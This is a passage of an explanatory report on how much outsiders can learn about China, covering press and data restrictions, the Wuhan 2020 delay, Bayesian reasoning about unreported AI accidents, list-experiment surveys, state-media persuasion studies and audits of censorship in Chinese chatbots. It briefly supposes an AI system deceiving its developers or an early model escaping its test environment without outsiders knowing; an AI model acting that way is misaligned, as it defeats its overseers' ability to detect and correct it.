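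This is good evidence that coverage did not collapse. But a count of published stories misses those that went unreported because no reporter was there, and the data end in November 2021, before the American bureaus shrank further. One correspondent told The Wire China that they had nearly written that China was gaining from the war in Iran, but then went to Guangdong and saw how badly manufacturers there were struggling with higher costs. Relying on assistants also shifts the danger to Chinese citizens. Four in ten correspondents in the 2026 survey said officials or others had harassed or intimidated their local staff.

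The visa system may also affect which subjects foreigners read about. The *Financial Times*, a business newspaper, has five reporters in China. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told The Wire China that the authorities prefer outlets that write about companies, because such reporting helps attract investment. If she is right, a new Chinese AI model will get more foreign coverage than a dispute over whether it was safe to build.

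### Records, fieldwork and travel

For years, researchers abroad learned much about China from databases open to anyone who paid. The largest academic one, CNKI, holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in the country. In April 2023 it cut off foreign universities from part of its collection, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that the lost material included theses, conference papers, the census and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, the authorities restricted foreign access to company registrations, patents and government purchasing documents, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by investingLive.

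The *Journal* linked the restrictions to American think tanks, whose reports had alarmed senior officials by using public Chinese records. *China's Data Crackdown, ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) gives the army's purchases of computer chips as one of the reports' subjects. The *Journal* named CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as one of the think tanks. In 2022 its researchers had identified 97 AI chips in public army purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Arguments for export controls depend on facts of this kind, which the restrictions made harder to find.

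Accounts written in 2023 may now be out of date, because CNKI has since restored much of the access it cut. The University of California began to regain its suspended databases in March 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*, and Stanford could read Chinese dissertations again by that April. But outsiders have fewer lawsuits to study, because Chinese courts put about 10 million judgments on their national website in 2022, down from about 19 million in 2020.

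Scholars can still travel to China to use its libraries and archives. But Steve Tsang, director of the China Institute at the University of London's School of Oriental and African Studies, points out that a Chinese institution must first accept them as visitors, and that the party leads all such institutions (Voice of America, via Chinascope). The Wire China found that academics and business leaders have also become more reluctant to talk to foreign journalists, even over coffee. When a well-known phone maker invited one financial journalist to see a new product, it asked for the journalist's passport so that state security could approve the visit.

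In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had also advised leading AI researchers and company founders to avoid travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets. Foreigners therefore have fewer chances to learn, through informal conversations at conferences, what Chinese researchers worry about and which projects have failed.

### Wuhan, January 2020

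The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented recent case of China delaying bad news. On December 30, 2019, the health authority in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about an unexplained pneumonia. Somebody leaked it online within hours. The next day the authority announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. Police then announced they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and two days later they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang.

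On January 3 the national health commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team in Shanghai worked out its genome by January 5 and published it on January 11 without approval. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the following day. For much of this time Wuhan reported no new cases, although patients were still arriving at its hospitals. On January 14 the head of the health commission told provincial officials in a private conference call that the situation was grave. The public had to wait until January 20, when a well-known doctor said on television that the disease was spreading from person to person. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

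Foreigners knew about the outbreak almost at once and had the genome within two weeks, but they lacked the most important fact for about three weeks. Some of the delay began with local officials, who had reasons to hide the problem from Beijing as well as from the public, so the national government was partly a victim of its own system. Zhang and Barr (2020) argue that censorship had become part of how people in China think, which would make it hard to suspend in an emergency.

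China was much quicker to give warning than in 2002 and 2003, when it hid the extent of the SARS epidemic for months. Many governments, including the American one, also made poor use of the warning. But an epidemic is unusually hard to hide, because patients turn up in other cities and countries. An AI system that deceived its developers inside a data centre might leave no trace visible to outsiders.

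### What is hidden about Chinese AI, and what is open

Much about Chinese AI is public. Outsiders can test open-weight models, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3. DeepSeek has published detailed papers on its training methods. China publishes its AI regulations and lists of the chatbots its regulator has registered. Two leading developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their revenue, losses and research spending. Outsiders probably know more about how the best Chinese models work than how the best American ones do.

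The same sources contain little about what went wrong during development. Testing a downloaded model may reveal dangerous abilities, but not whether an earlier version escaped its test environment or an engineer objected to its release. A platform could have legal grounds to delete news of a serious accident as a rumour, a threat to national security or a cause of panic. If the pattern King and colleagues found still holds, censors would leave up most complaints about a useless chatbot but delete most posts about an accident that drew angry crowds to a company's gates.

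Outsiders can see some of China's military purchases in tender documents, but they cannot tell what share of the total these make up. Disagreements among the country's leaders are even harder to see. Specialists also often have to guess what happens inside companies, as Victor Shih did about an off switch at DeepSeek.

Some of this ignorance comes from language rather than censorship. Many public documents go unread abroad because few foreign AI specialists know Chinese, and a translation can change the meaning. The word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese plan for "AI *anquan*" might concern systems that escape human control, hackers or forbidden political content. English readers may think that Chinese officials share the worries of a Californian AI laboratory if the translation says only "AI safety", or that they do not care about accidents if it says only "AI security".

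Fewer people can now correct such mistakes. About 15,000 American students went to China in the 2011–12 academic year, but fewer than 500 did in 2022–23. In February 2026, the *Washington Post* laid off its last China correspondents, who were working from outside the country. A former American official who negotiated journalist visas told The Wire China that with too little reporting, Americans risk believing that the Chinese are "10 feet tall".

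### Secrecy in the United States

In a reply to Tomás B., Erich_Grunewald said a Chinese project would be more secretive. Another commenter, ProgramCrafter, objected that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, and would call the two countries "equally opaque".

He has a good case on technical matters. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. American companies have also kept quiet about security failures. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Until May 2024, the company also had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it.

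The American government keeps secrets as well. It classifies much of what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do with AI. Its largest secret weapons programme, the Manhattan Project, built an atomic bomb before most of Congress knew about the project, though Erich_Grunewald, who mentions it, thinks it too old to count for much. More recently, the National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the practice in 2013. California's new incident reports go to state officials, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

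Yet most of these secrets came out because somebody told a reporter whose newspaper could print the story without asking the government. OpenAI dropped the threat to its former employees' shares within days of the press revealing it. A Chinese employee has no such outlet at home. "Equally opaque" therefore fairly describes what the companies choose to publish, but not what outsiders eventually find out. Finding out can still take more than a year, as it did with the OpenAI break-in.

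### How to read silence

Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese company had a serious AI accident last year. Nobody has reported one, and for simplicity nobody ever reports an accident that did not happen. How far the silence should reassure the outsider depends on *s*, the chance that people abroad would have heard of a real accident by now. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new chance of an accident is:

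0.3(1 − *s*) / [0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7]

| Chance that a real accident would be reported | Chance of an accident, given silence |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

A lack of reported accidents is good evidence that there were none if reporters and whistleblowers would expose four in five, but very weak evidence if they would expose only one in five. Nobody knows the true share for either country, and it surely varies with the kind of accident. The share also rises with time, so five years without reports is stronger evidence than a month.

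Chinese censorship can hide bad news, so a lack of reported accidents in China does not show that few happened. Anyone who concluded from Wuhan's reports in early January 2020 that the COVID-19 outbreak had stopped was overlooking this censorship. Concluding from published AI accidents that Chinese companies have fewer than American ones is the same mistake, because the American list would be longer even if the true numbers were equal.

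The opposite mistake is to take silence as proof that China is hiding something. In the table, silence never raises the chance of an accident above the original 30%, however secretive the country is. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some American officials treated the inspectors' failure to find banned weapons as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them. The invaders found no stockpiles either. An American who grows more certain that China has a secret superintelligence project because they hear nothing about it makes the same mistake. The belief is particularly hard to correct because no lack of evidence can count against it.

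Unlike silence, a sudden wave of deletions can be evidence of an accident. Suppose censors would start deleting posts about a company in 40% of cases where it had an accident and 10% of cases where it had not. If the estimated chance of an accident was 30% beforehand, seeing the deletions would raise it to about 63%. An accident would still not be certain, because censors also delete false rumours, as they did with the story about salt.

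## How far can surveys of Chinese opinion be believed?

In surveys, at least nine in ten Chinese citizens usually say they are satisfied with their national government, a level that elected governments rarely reach. Some may be afraid to say otherwise. If so, outsiders know less than it seems about what Chinese people think, including about AI and the United States.

### Thirteen years of high marks

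The longest independent series of such surveys comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) describes eight rounds of face-to-face interviews, held between 2003 and 2016 with more than 31,000 people in cities and the countryside. According to Harvard, foreign polling firms are not allowed to conduct surveys in China themselves, so the Ash Center designed the questions and a Chinese company did the interviewing.

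| Level of government | Satisfied, 2003 | Satisfied, 2011 | Satisfied, 2016 | "Very satisfied", 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86% | 92% | 93% | 32% |
| Provincial | 75% | 86% | 82% | 30% |
| County | 52% | 72% | 74% | 18% |
| Township | 44% | 64% | 70% | 13% |

The 93% for the central government is less enthusiastic than it sounds, because about two-thirds of those people chose "fairly satisfied" over "very satisfied".

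Chinese people are also less satisfied with local government than with national government, whereas Americans tend to prefer their local leaders to those in Washington. Chinese people may have more reason to complain about local officials, who collect fees and run clinics, or they may feel safer complaining about a township than about Xi Jinping. Censors also leave many complaints about local officials online, so the pattern fits both explanations.

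Many answers reflect real conditions. Satisfaction with local government rose most among poorer and inland people, who gained most from new welfare programmes. For example, the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% in 2005 to 83% in 2011. People's opinions of their local air also matched that day's pollution readings fairly well. In a separate survey in June 2016, two-thirds said they would definitely or probably consider joining a protest about air pollution, which suggests that many people were not too afraid to give interviewers politically sensitive answers.

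But this evidence is mostly about changes and differences, not the overall level. If people's answers are always too positive by the same amount, surveys can still show whether opinion is improving. Even the changes are hard to interpret if fear grew during the period. The share of people who considered local officials clean rose from 44% in January 2015 to 65% in March 2016, at the height of Xi's campaign against corruption. Cunningham and colleagues think the campaign impressed the public, but it may also have made some people more careful about what they said.

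### How to ask a dangerous question

Preference falsification means misstating one's opinion for fear of punishment or disapproval. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain why communist governments in the Soviet bloc collapsed so suddenly when their citizens had seemed loyal. If everyone hides their discontent, nobody knows how widespread it is until it becomes safe to show it.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any one of them having to state it. It works like this:

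1. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random.
2. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and each person reports only *how many* they agree with. Suppose the average is 2.00.
3. The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the national leadership". Suppose the average is 2.65.
4. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The extra 0.65 must come from the sensitive one, so about 65% of people agree with it.

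If 90% of people agree with the same statement when researchers ask them directly, the estimated amount of preference falsification is 25 percentage points.

The method protects respondents because a person who answers "three" could agree with any three of the five statements. It doesn't protect someone who agrees with all five or none, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

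List experiments are also much less precise than direct questions. If each group has 1,000 people and the standard deviation of their answers (a measure of how widely they vary) is 0.9, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) ≈ 0.08

The true share in the example could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 73%. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of error of about 2 points.

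### How much support is real?

Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in a study for *The China Quarterly*. They ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 new respondents. They set quotas so that the samples matched the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Their lists had three harmless statements instead of four.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly (June 2020) | Agree according to the lists |
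|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I fear the consequences | 8% of those unwilling to protest | nearly 40% of everyone |

On average, people overstated their support for the party by 25 to 29 points when they answered directly. An earlier study by Frye and colleagues found an equivalent gap of only 7 points for Vladimir Putin in Russia. Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed 21 studies and found an average gap of 14 points for authoritarian governments. Carter, Carter and Schick think real support in China may be lower than their lists suggest, because some people would worry about online surveillance even when reporting only a number.

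A common objection to list experiments is that a longer list can by itself make people report agreeing with fewer statements than they really do. People may overlook a statement or feel silly agreeing with nearly everything. If this lowered the second group's average by 0.10 in the example above, real support would be 75%, not 65%, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 15. Frye and colleagues later warned that this effect can make a popular leader look less popular than he is.

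The effect of longer lists probably explains part of the Chinese result. But that effect lowers every estimate, so it can't explain why far more people admitted to fear through the lists than in direct answers.

Careless answers could pull every estimate towards 50%, lowering support for Xi and raising fear of protest. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and that difference of 0.5 becomes an estimate of 50%. But about 60% of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring 94% down to 67%. Carter, Carter and Schick left out the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and their results hardly changed when they also removed people who seemed inattentive.

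The clearest sign of fear is a difference between ethnic groups. When asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, they were about 20 percentage points less likely to support him. Minorities such as the Uyghurs face much harsher repression, so they have more reason to hide their views. List length and carelessness do not easily explain why the order of the two groups reversed.

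Other list experiments also find majority support. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares five studies. Li, Shi and Zhu found that 62% trusted national leaders. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) surveyed people online and, by Hickel's account, found that 66% had confidence in the national government. However, its sample was younger, richer and more urban than the Chinese population. Nicholson and Huang found 77% support for the central government and 67% for local government. This suggests that people do prefer the central government to local government, since the difference remains when nobody has to state an opinion directly.

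Wenfang Tang's study is the exception, with a gap of only 4 points between direct and indirect answers. But its interviews were face to face, and people in such surveys sometimes count the statements on their fingers, which can give their answers away. Some of the statements were also easy to check, such as whether a person attended a sports match every week. People therefore had less reason to trust the method to hide their answers.

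Other researchers have looked for fear without using lists. One test, used in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), is whether people choose "don't know" more often on questions about the government than on harmless political questions. The paper also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they heard that a survey was connected with the party. They may not have been afraid, or they may have assumed that the party could see any survey, whoever ran it.

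Together, the studies suggest that between 60% and 80% of Chinese citizens really supported their national government, compared with 93% in the Ash Center's last survey. All five list studies collected their data before the protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022, so support may have changed since. Carter, Carter and Schick ran their surveys in 2020, when China had very few Covid cases and many other countries were struggling, which may have made the government unusually popular.

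### What people say about the United States

Three recent surveys that asked Chinese people about the United States reached them in different ways. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, an American nonprofit, in which interviewers dialled mobile numbers at random. *Threat and Opportunity*, from the Carter Center, describes "China Pulse", the Carter Center and Emory University's twice-yearly survey of volunteers from a Chinese company's panel. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, used an online sample with quotas for age, gender, region and urban or rural residence.

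| | Chicago Council and Carter Center | China Pulse | Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | April–June 2025 | October 2025–January 2026 | July and September 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,002 | 2,506 | 2,000 |
| View of the US | 17% call it a friend, 83% do not | 34 out of 100 | 2.38 out of 5 |
| The US as a rival | 55% call economic competition with it a major threat | 73% call it a threat to national security | 79% say it is trying to contain China |
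| Cooperation | 61% want a mix of cooperation and limiting US power | 75% see common interests in trade, 68% in technological innovation | Trade has the most room for cooperation, at 3.31 out of 5 |

Across the surveys, most people have a low opinion of the United States but still want to work with it. If Tsinghua's scale starts at 1, its average of 2.38 equals about 35 out of 100, almost the same as in China Pulse. Americans rate China similarly, at 37 out of 100 in Pew's recent polling.

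Only the telephone survey had a random sample, but the pollsters drew 91,806 numbers to obtain 1,002 interviews, and people who agree to discuss foreign policy with a stranger may be unusual. Chinese phone companies also register numbers under their owners' real names, so a cautious person might not believe a promise of anonymity. In another survey, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked only about foreign policy to avoid sensitive domestic subjects, according to its *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*. This probably helps, but the party also has a well-known position on the United States, which respondents may hesitate to contradict.

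Chinese opinions of the United States can change quickly. On May 12, 2025, while Kafura and colleagues' interviewers were still making calls, the two governments announced a truce in their trade war. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% before that date to 20% afterwards, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. If about half the interviews took place before the truce, the margins of error on these changes are 6 to 7 points, so the 7-point rise is barely larger than chance would produce, while the 10-point rise is more convincing.

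In China Pulse, the share of respondents who see the United States as a threat rose from 61% in the summer of 2025 to 73% in the following survey. But the summer survey was a trial, and the researchers were still refining their questions, so changes in wording may explain part of the increase. Among those who saw a threat, 83% named Taiwan, 80% named trade, and only 31% named American political values.

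Tsinghua's report needs more careful reading, partly because the centre's job includes explaining China's policy positions to foreigners. The report also puts support for trade retaliation against the United States at 85% but "complete support" at 95%, although the figures for two subgroups are only 49% and 56%. This looks like an editing mistake, and it does not discredit the whole survey. The other results are close enough to those of the two American-run surveys to be believable.

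### Is China really so optimistic about AI?

*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports that 87% of people in China trusted AI in a 2025 poll by Edelman, an American public relations firm, compared with 67% in Brazil, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Fear is unlikely to explain the 55-point gap with the United States. Even if Chinese respondents overstated their trust in AI as much as they overstate their support for the party, about 59% would still trust it, nearly twice the American share. They probably overstate it much less, because distrusting AI is not a crime.

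But the size of the difference depends on the question. In the same poll, 54% of Chinese people and 17% of Americans said they embraced greater use of AI, according to Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025). In a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese people thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Another survey, cited in Stanford's AI Index, puts the Chinese figure above 85% and the American one below 45%. Chinese people are more positive every time, but their figures range from 54% to 87%.

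One reason to doubt the highest figures is that some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey on military AI in nine countries, in which most questions received about 900 answers from China. On a scale from 1 to 7, Chinese respondents gave an average of 5.49 to the statement that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They also gave an average of 4.98 when asked how appropriate it would be for an AI defence system to find and destroy enemy units without human intervention. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, though the two positions contradict each other. Some respondents may think defence is a special case, but many were probably just inclined to say yes.

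Who answers a survey can matter even more. According to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 93% of employees in China deliberately use AI at work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that about 72% of the Chinese workforce does jobs that require physical presence, such as factory work, construction and deliveries. Some couriers and builders use AI too, but 93% is hard to believe for the whole workforce. KPMG's sample probably contained far too many office workers, whose reasons to like or fear AI differ from those of other workers.

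Many Chinese people tell researchers that they worry about their own jobs. ChinaTalk cites a report in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, in which about 72% of young respondents were worried about finding good jobs and the effects of AI. The research institute of the technology company Tencent surveyed more than 3,000 internet users and found that nearly 80% feared AI would make their skills less valuable. People have little reason to hide this worry, since the party's own newspaper publishes such figures.

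Qian argues in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* that much of the apparent enthusiasm is adaptation. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in state companies had lost their jobs as the government shut or restructured failing firms. Qian thinks people learned from this and other upheavals that they had to adapt to change because they could not stop it. Someone who expects AI to take over office work regardless of their opinion may well decide to learn it quickly and say they welcome it. This would explain how the same population can be both optimistic and anxious, though the surveys do not test the explanation directly.

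Fewer surveys ask about the dangers that most concern people who want limits on AI. Tsinghua's researchers asked respondents how much each of 17 possible threats endangered China. About 30% rated uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence a high or very high threat, compared with 34% for the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, and 60% for strategic competition with the United States. Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th by average rating, slightly ahead of nuclear war. So the Chinese public has some concern about uncontrolled AI, but worries more about rivalry with the United States.

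*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in which people in both countries trust their own government most to govern AI and the rival government least. Fear may lead Chinese respondents to overstate their trust in their own government. Fear is less necessary to explain their distrust of the American government, since Americans also distrust China's and have no reason to hide their views. In both countries, people who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation trust everyone more, including the rival government.

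### Honest answers, limited information

Fear distorts an answer most when the party has an obvious preferred answer and might punish people for giving another. But an answer can be perfectly honest and still depend on censorship, because censors influence what people know. The two problems affect different questions:

| Subject of the question | Distortion from fear | Influence of censorship on the opinion itself |
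|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping or one-party rule | Large | Large |
| Local officials and services | Moderate | Small, because people have their own experience |
| The United States | Probably moderate | Large |
| Whether AI is good for society | Probably small | Moderate |
| Using AI, or worrying about one's job | Very small | Small |

These ratings are judgements, because the list experiments covered support for the government, not views on AI or the United States. Chinese people who admire the United States have some reason to keep quiet, so the 17% figure for those who call it a friend may be too low. Even honest answers would depend heavily on what editors and censors let people read, since few people in China have visited the United States and 81% of respondents in Tsinghua's survey said they learned about foreign countries from news reports.

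Tsinghua's researchers tested this with a survey experiment. They gave randomly chosen groups different news reports about trade with the United States, then asked them to rate the country out of 100. The average rating was 41 among people who read nothing, 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Neutral reports raised the rating by 9 points, which suggests that the news people normally see is more hostile than neutral. However, the researchers measured opinions right after people read the reports, so the effect may not last. Some respondents may also have taken a friendly article as a sign that it was safe to give a friendly answer.

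News coverage probably affects views on AI as well. Vivian Wang of the *New York Times* suggested in March 2026 that Chinese optimism may come partly from how the government and industry leaders talk about AI, as quoted in *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). People can judge for themselves whether a chatbot helps them at work, but they depend on others to tell them whether a company's most advanced system is under control. If censors removed news of an accident, people who had never heard of it could honestly tell a pollster that AI seemed safe, and a list experiment would give the same result.

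## Do Chinese state media and chatbots change what foreigners believe?

The Chinese government can censor news at home, but abroad it has to persuade people who can easily read other sources. It funds foreign-language broadcasters such as CGTN, and many foreigners now use chatbots from companies that must obey Chinese censorship rules. Experiments show that a few minutes of video can change what people tell pollsters. Audits show that Chinese chatbots often slant their answers or refuse to give them, but almost no studies have tested whether the chatbots change users' minds about China.

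### Two videos and a questionnaire

In 2022, Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and four colleagues questioned 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Britain but not the United States. Their study, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, used real government videos. The researchers worked from 19,791 CGTN segments and 1,117 videos by ShareAmerica, a State Department platform, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*

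The Chinese videos showed, for example, the national legislature acting on public demands or the party lifting people out of poverty. The American videos praised civil liberties and diversity and promoted entrepreneurship. A co-author writes in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024) that the Chinese videos were clearly labeled with their source and factually accurate, but obviously slanted.

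The researchers put each person at random into one of four groups, which watched two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. Everyone then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American style of political system in their own country, and answered a similar question about the economy. The co-author gives these results:

| Prefer the Chinese model | After nature videos | After two Chinese videos | After one of each |
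|---|---|---|---|
| Political system | 16% | 54% | 32% |
| Economic system | 30% | 58% | 40% |

A 38-point shift is far too large to be chance, since each group had roughly 1,570 people. Results for single countries are much less certain because each group had only about 80 people per country. The Chinese videos had the most effect in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

Accounts differ on the group that saw both sides. Stanford SCCEI says the group shifted towards China's political system by 6 points instead of 16, and that it preferred China's model on average. If the co-author's figure of 32% is right, about two-thirds of the group still preferred the American system.

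The scale may also make the change look larger than it was. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, people answered on a six-point scale, which has no midpoint. Someone who moved from slightly favouring one system to slightly favouring the other would therefore count as having changed sides.

The co-author concludes that China's messaging is more effective than America's, because the American videos raised support for the American political system by only 8 points. But the two sets of videos were about equally persuasive when measured by the share of people who switched out of those who could. In the nature-video group, 84% already preferred the American system, so the American videos could win over at most 16%, and they won over about half of those. The Chinese videos lowered the 84% by 38 points, which means about 45% of those who could switch did. The difference in how many people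 could switch might also explain the result for people who saw both sides, since five times as many could switch towards China as away from it.

Many respondents also knew little about China. In *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023), 43% of those who saw only nature videos believed China had a democratic political system, and 48% believed its citizens had a right to free speech. People with so little information may change their minds easily, then change them back when they hear something else. Respondents answered right after watching, and neither summary of the experiment describes a later survey, so it is unclear whether any changes in opinion lasted. Mazzocco calls for research into long-term effects.

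### Who watches in ordinary life?

The respondents had to watch the videos, whereas most people never turn on CGTN. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a study that found CGTN had very few viewers in Britain. It also notes that the network's Spanish channel has not become widely popular in Latin America, despite reaching many more homes.

*How effective are Chinese media in shaping audiences' attitudes towards China?* (Madrid-Morales and Wasserman, 2022) surveyed 5,876 people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between 2017 and 2021 and found a "growing but limited" following for Chinese state media. People who got news from these outlets liked China more than others did, but they may have chosen the outlets because they already liked China.

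Even a large effect on viewers changes national opinion only slightly if the audience is small. If 3% of a country's adults watched CGTN and the whole 38-point shift lasted, national support for the Chinese political model would rise by about 1 point (0.03 × 38).

Two researchers from the 19-country study later tried to make the viewing more realistic. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Most could skip videos. Some feeds included Chinese state media clips, others included videos by influencers who praise China, and a comparison group's feeds included neither.

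The influencers made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. State media made people who could skip videos less favourable to it. The drop was about as large among people who had to watch everything, but that group was smaller and the result could be due to chance.

The audiences and videos both differed from those in the 19-country study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The state clips that did the most damage on the TikTok copy criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power, which Americans would be expected to dislike. The influencers mostly showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. Incerti and colleagues could not tell whether the influencers succeeded because of these subjects or because they did not openly work for a government.

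People watched 27% of the average state media clip, almost the same as for influencers' clips (28%) and more than for popular entertainment videos (20%). So CGTN's problem may be getting into people's feeds rather than holding their attention.

The influencers were particularly good at convincing Americans that China has a technologically advanced economy. Such videos could therefore have contributed a little to the belief that China is ahead in AI, though the experiment did not ask about AI. They are unlikely to be a main cause, because pro-China influencers appear fairly rarely in real feeds. The researchers found 204 such accounts among more than 23,000 that had used the hashtag "#China". None of the videos affected whether people tried to sign a petition condemning the Tiananmen killings, and nobody knows how long the change in attitudes lasts.

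### How censorship gets into a chatbot

A chatbot consists of a language model and the website or app through which people use it. Developers can introduce censorship at three stages:

1. **Choosing the training data.** A model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. If censors have deleted most posts about a protest, the model has less to learn from. A developer can also leave out whole websites.
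2. **Training the model to answer.** Developers next train the model on examples of good answers, or reward the answers they prefer. If the approved response to a question about Tiananmen is a refusal, the model learns to refuse, even if it learned the facts earlier.
3. **Adding filters to the service.** Separate software checks what users type and what the model writes. It can block a question, or erase an answer that has already begun to appear on the screen.

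Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before release. During a 2025 campaign by the internet regulator, Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

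Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of the first two stages but not the service's filters. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes DeepSeek's chatbot deleting its own answers on sensitive subjects. The same model on a user's own computer would not have the software that deletes them. A website may also give the model hidden instructions or search results, which can change its answers.

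A downloaded model may still refuse to answer questions censored in China, because it learned to refuse in training. But whoever downloads it can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. "DeepSeek" can therefore mean a filtered website, the original model or a copy that someone has altered, and the findings of an audit of one may not apply to the others.

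### What the audits found

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

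Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%.

Pan and Xu also looked for the cause of the refusals. The Chinese models were only somewhat franker in English, when they should have been much franker if gaps in Chinese-language text were the cause. The difference between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness cannot explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was a version from before the 2023 rules. That fits the idea that companies censor their models to obey the government, but one early model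 is weak evidence, and the researchers caution that they have not proved the cause.

CAISI, the AI testing body within the American government's standards agency, NIST, measures how often models agree with Chinese Communist Party claims rather than how often they refuse to answer. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones.

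TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Those figures are less alarming than "four times" suggests. CAISI is also not neutral. Howard Lutnick, who heads its parent department, used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But Pan and Xu, who work at American universities, found a difference in the same direction using another method.

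CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier DeepSeek figures because the questions changed.

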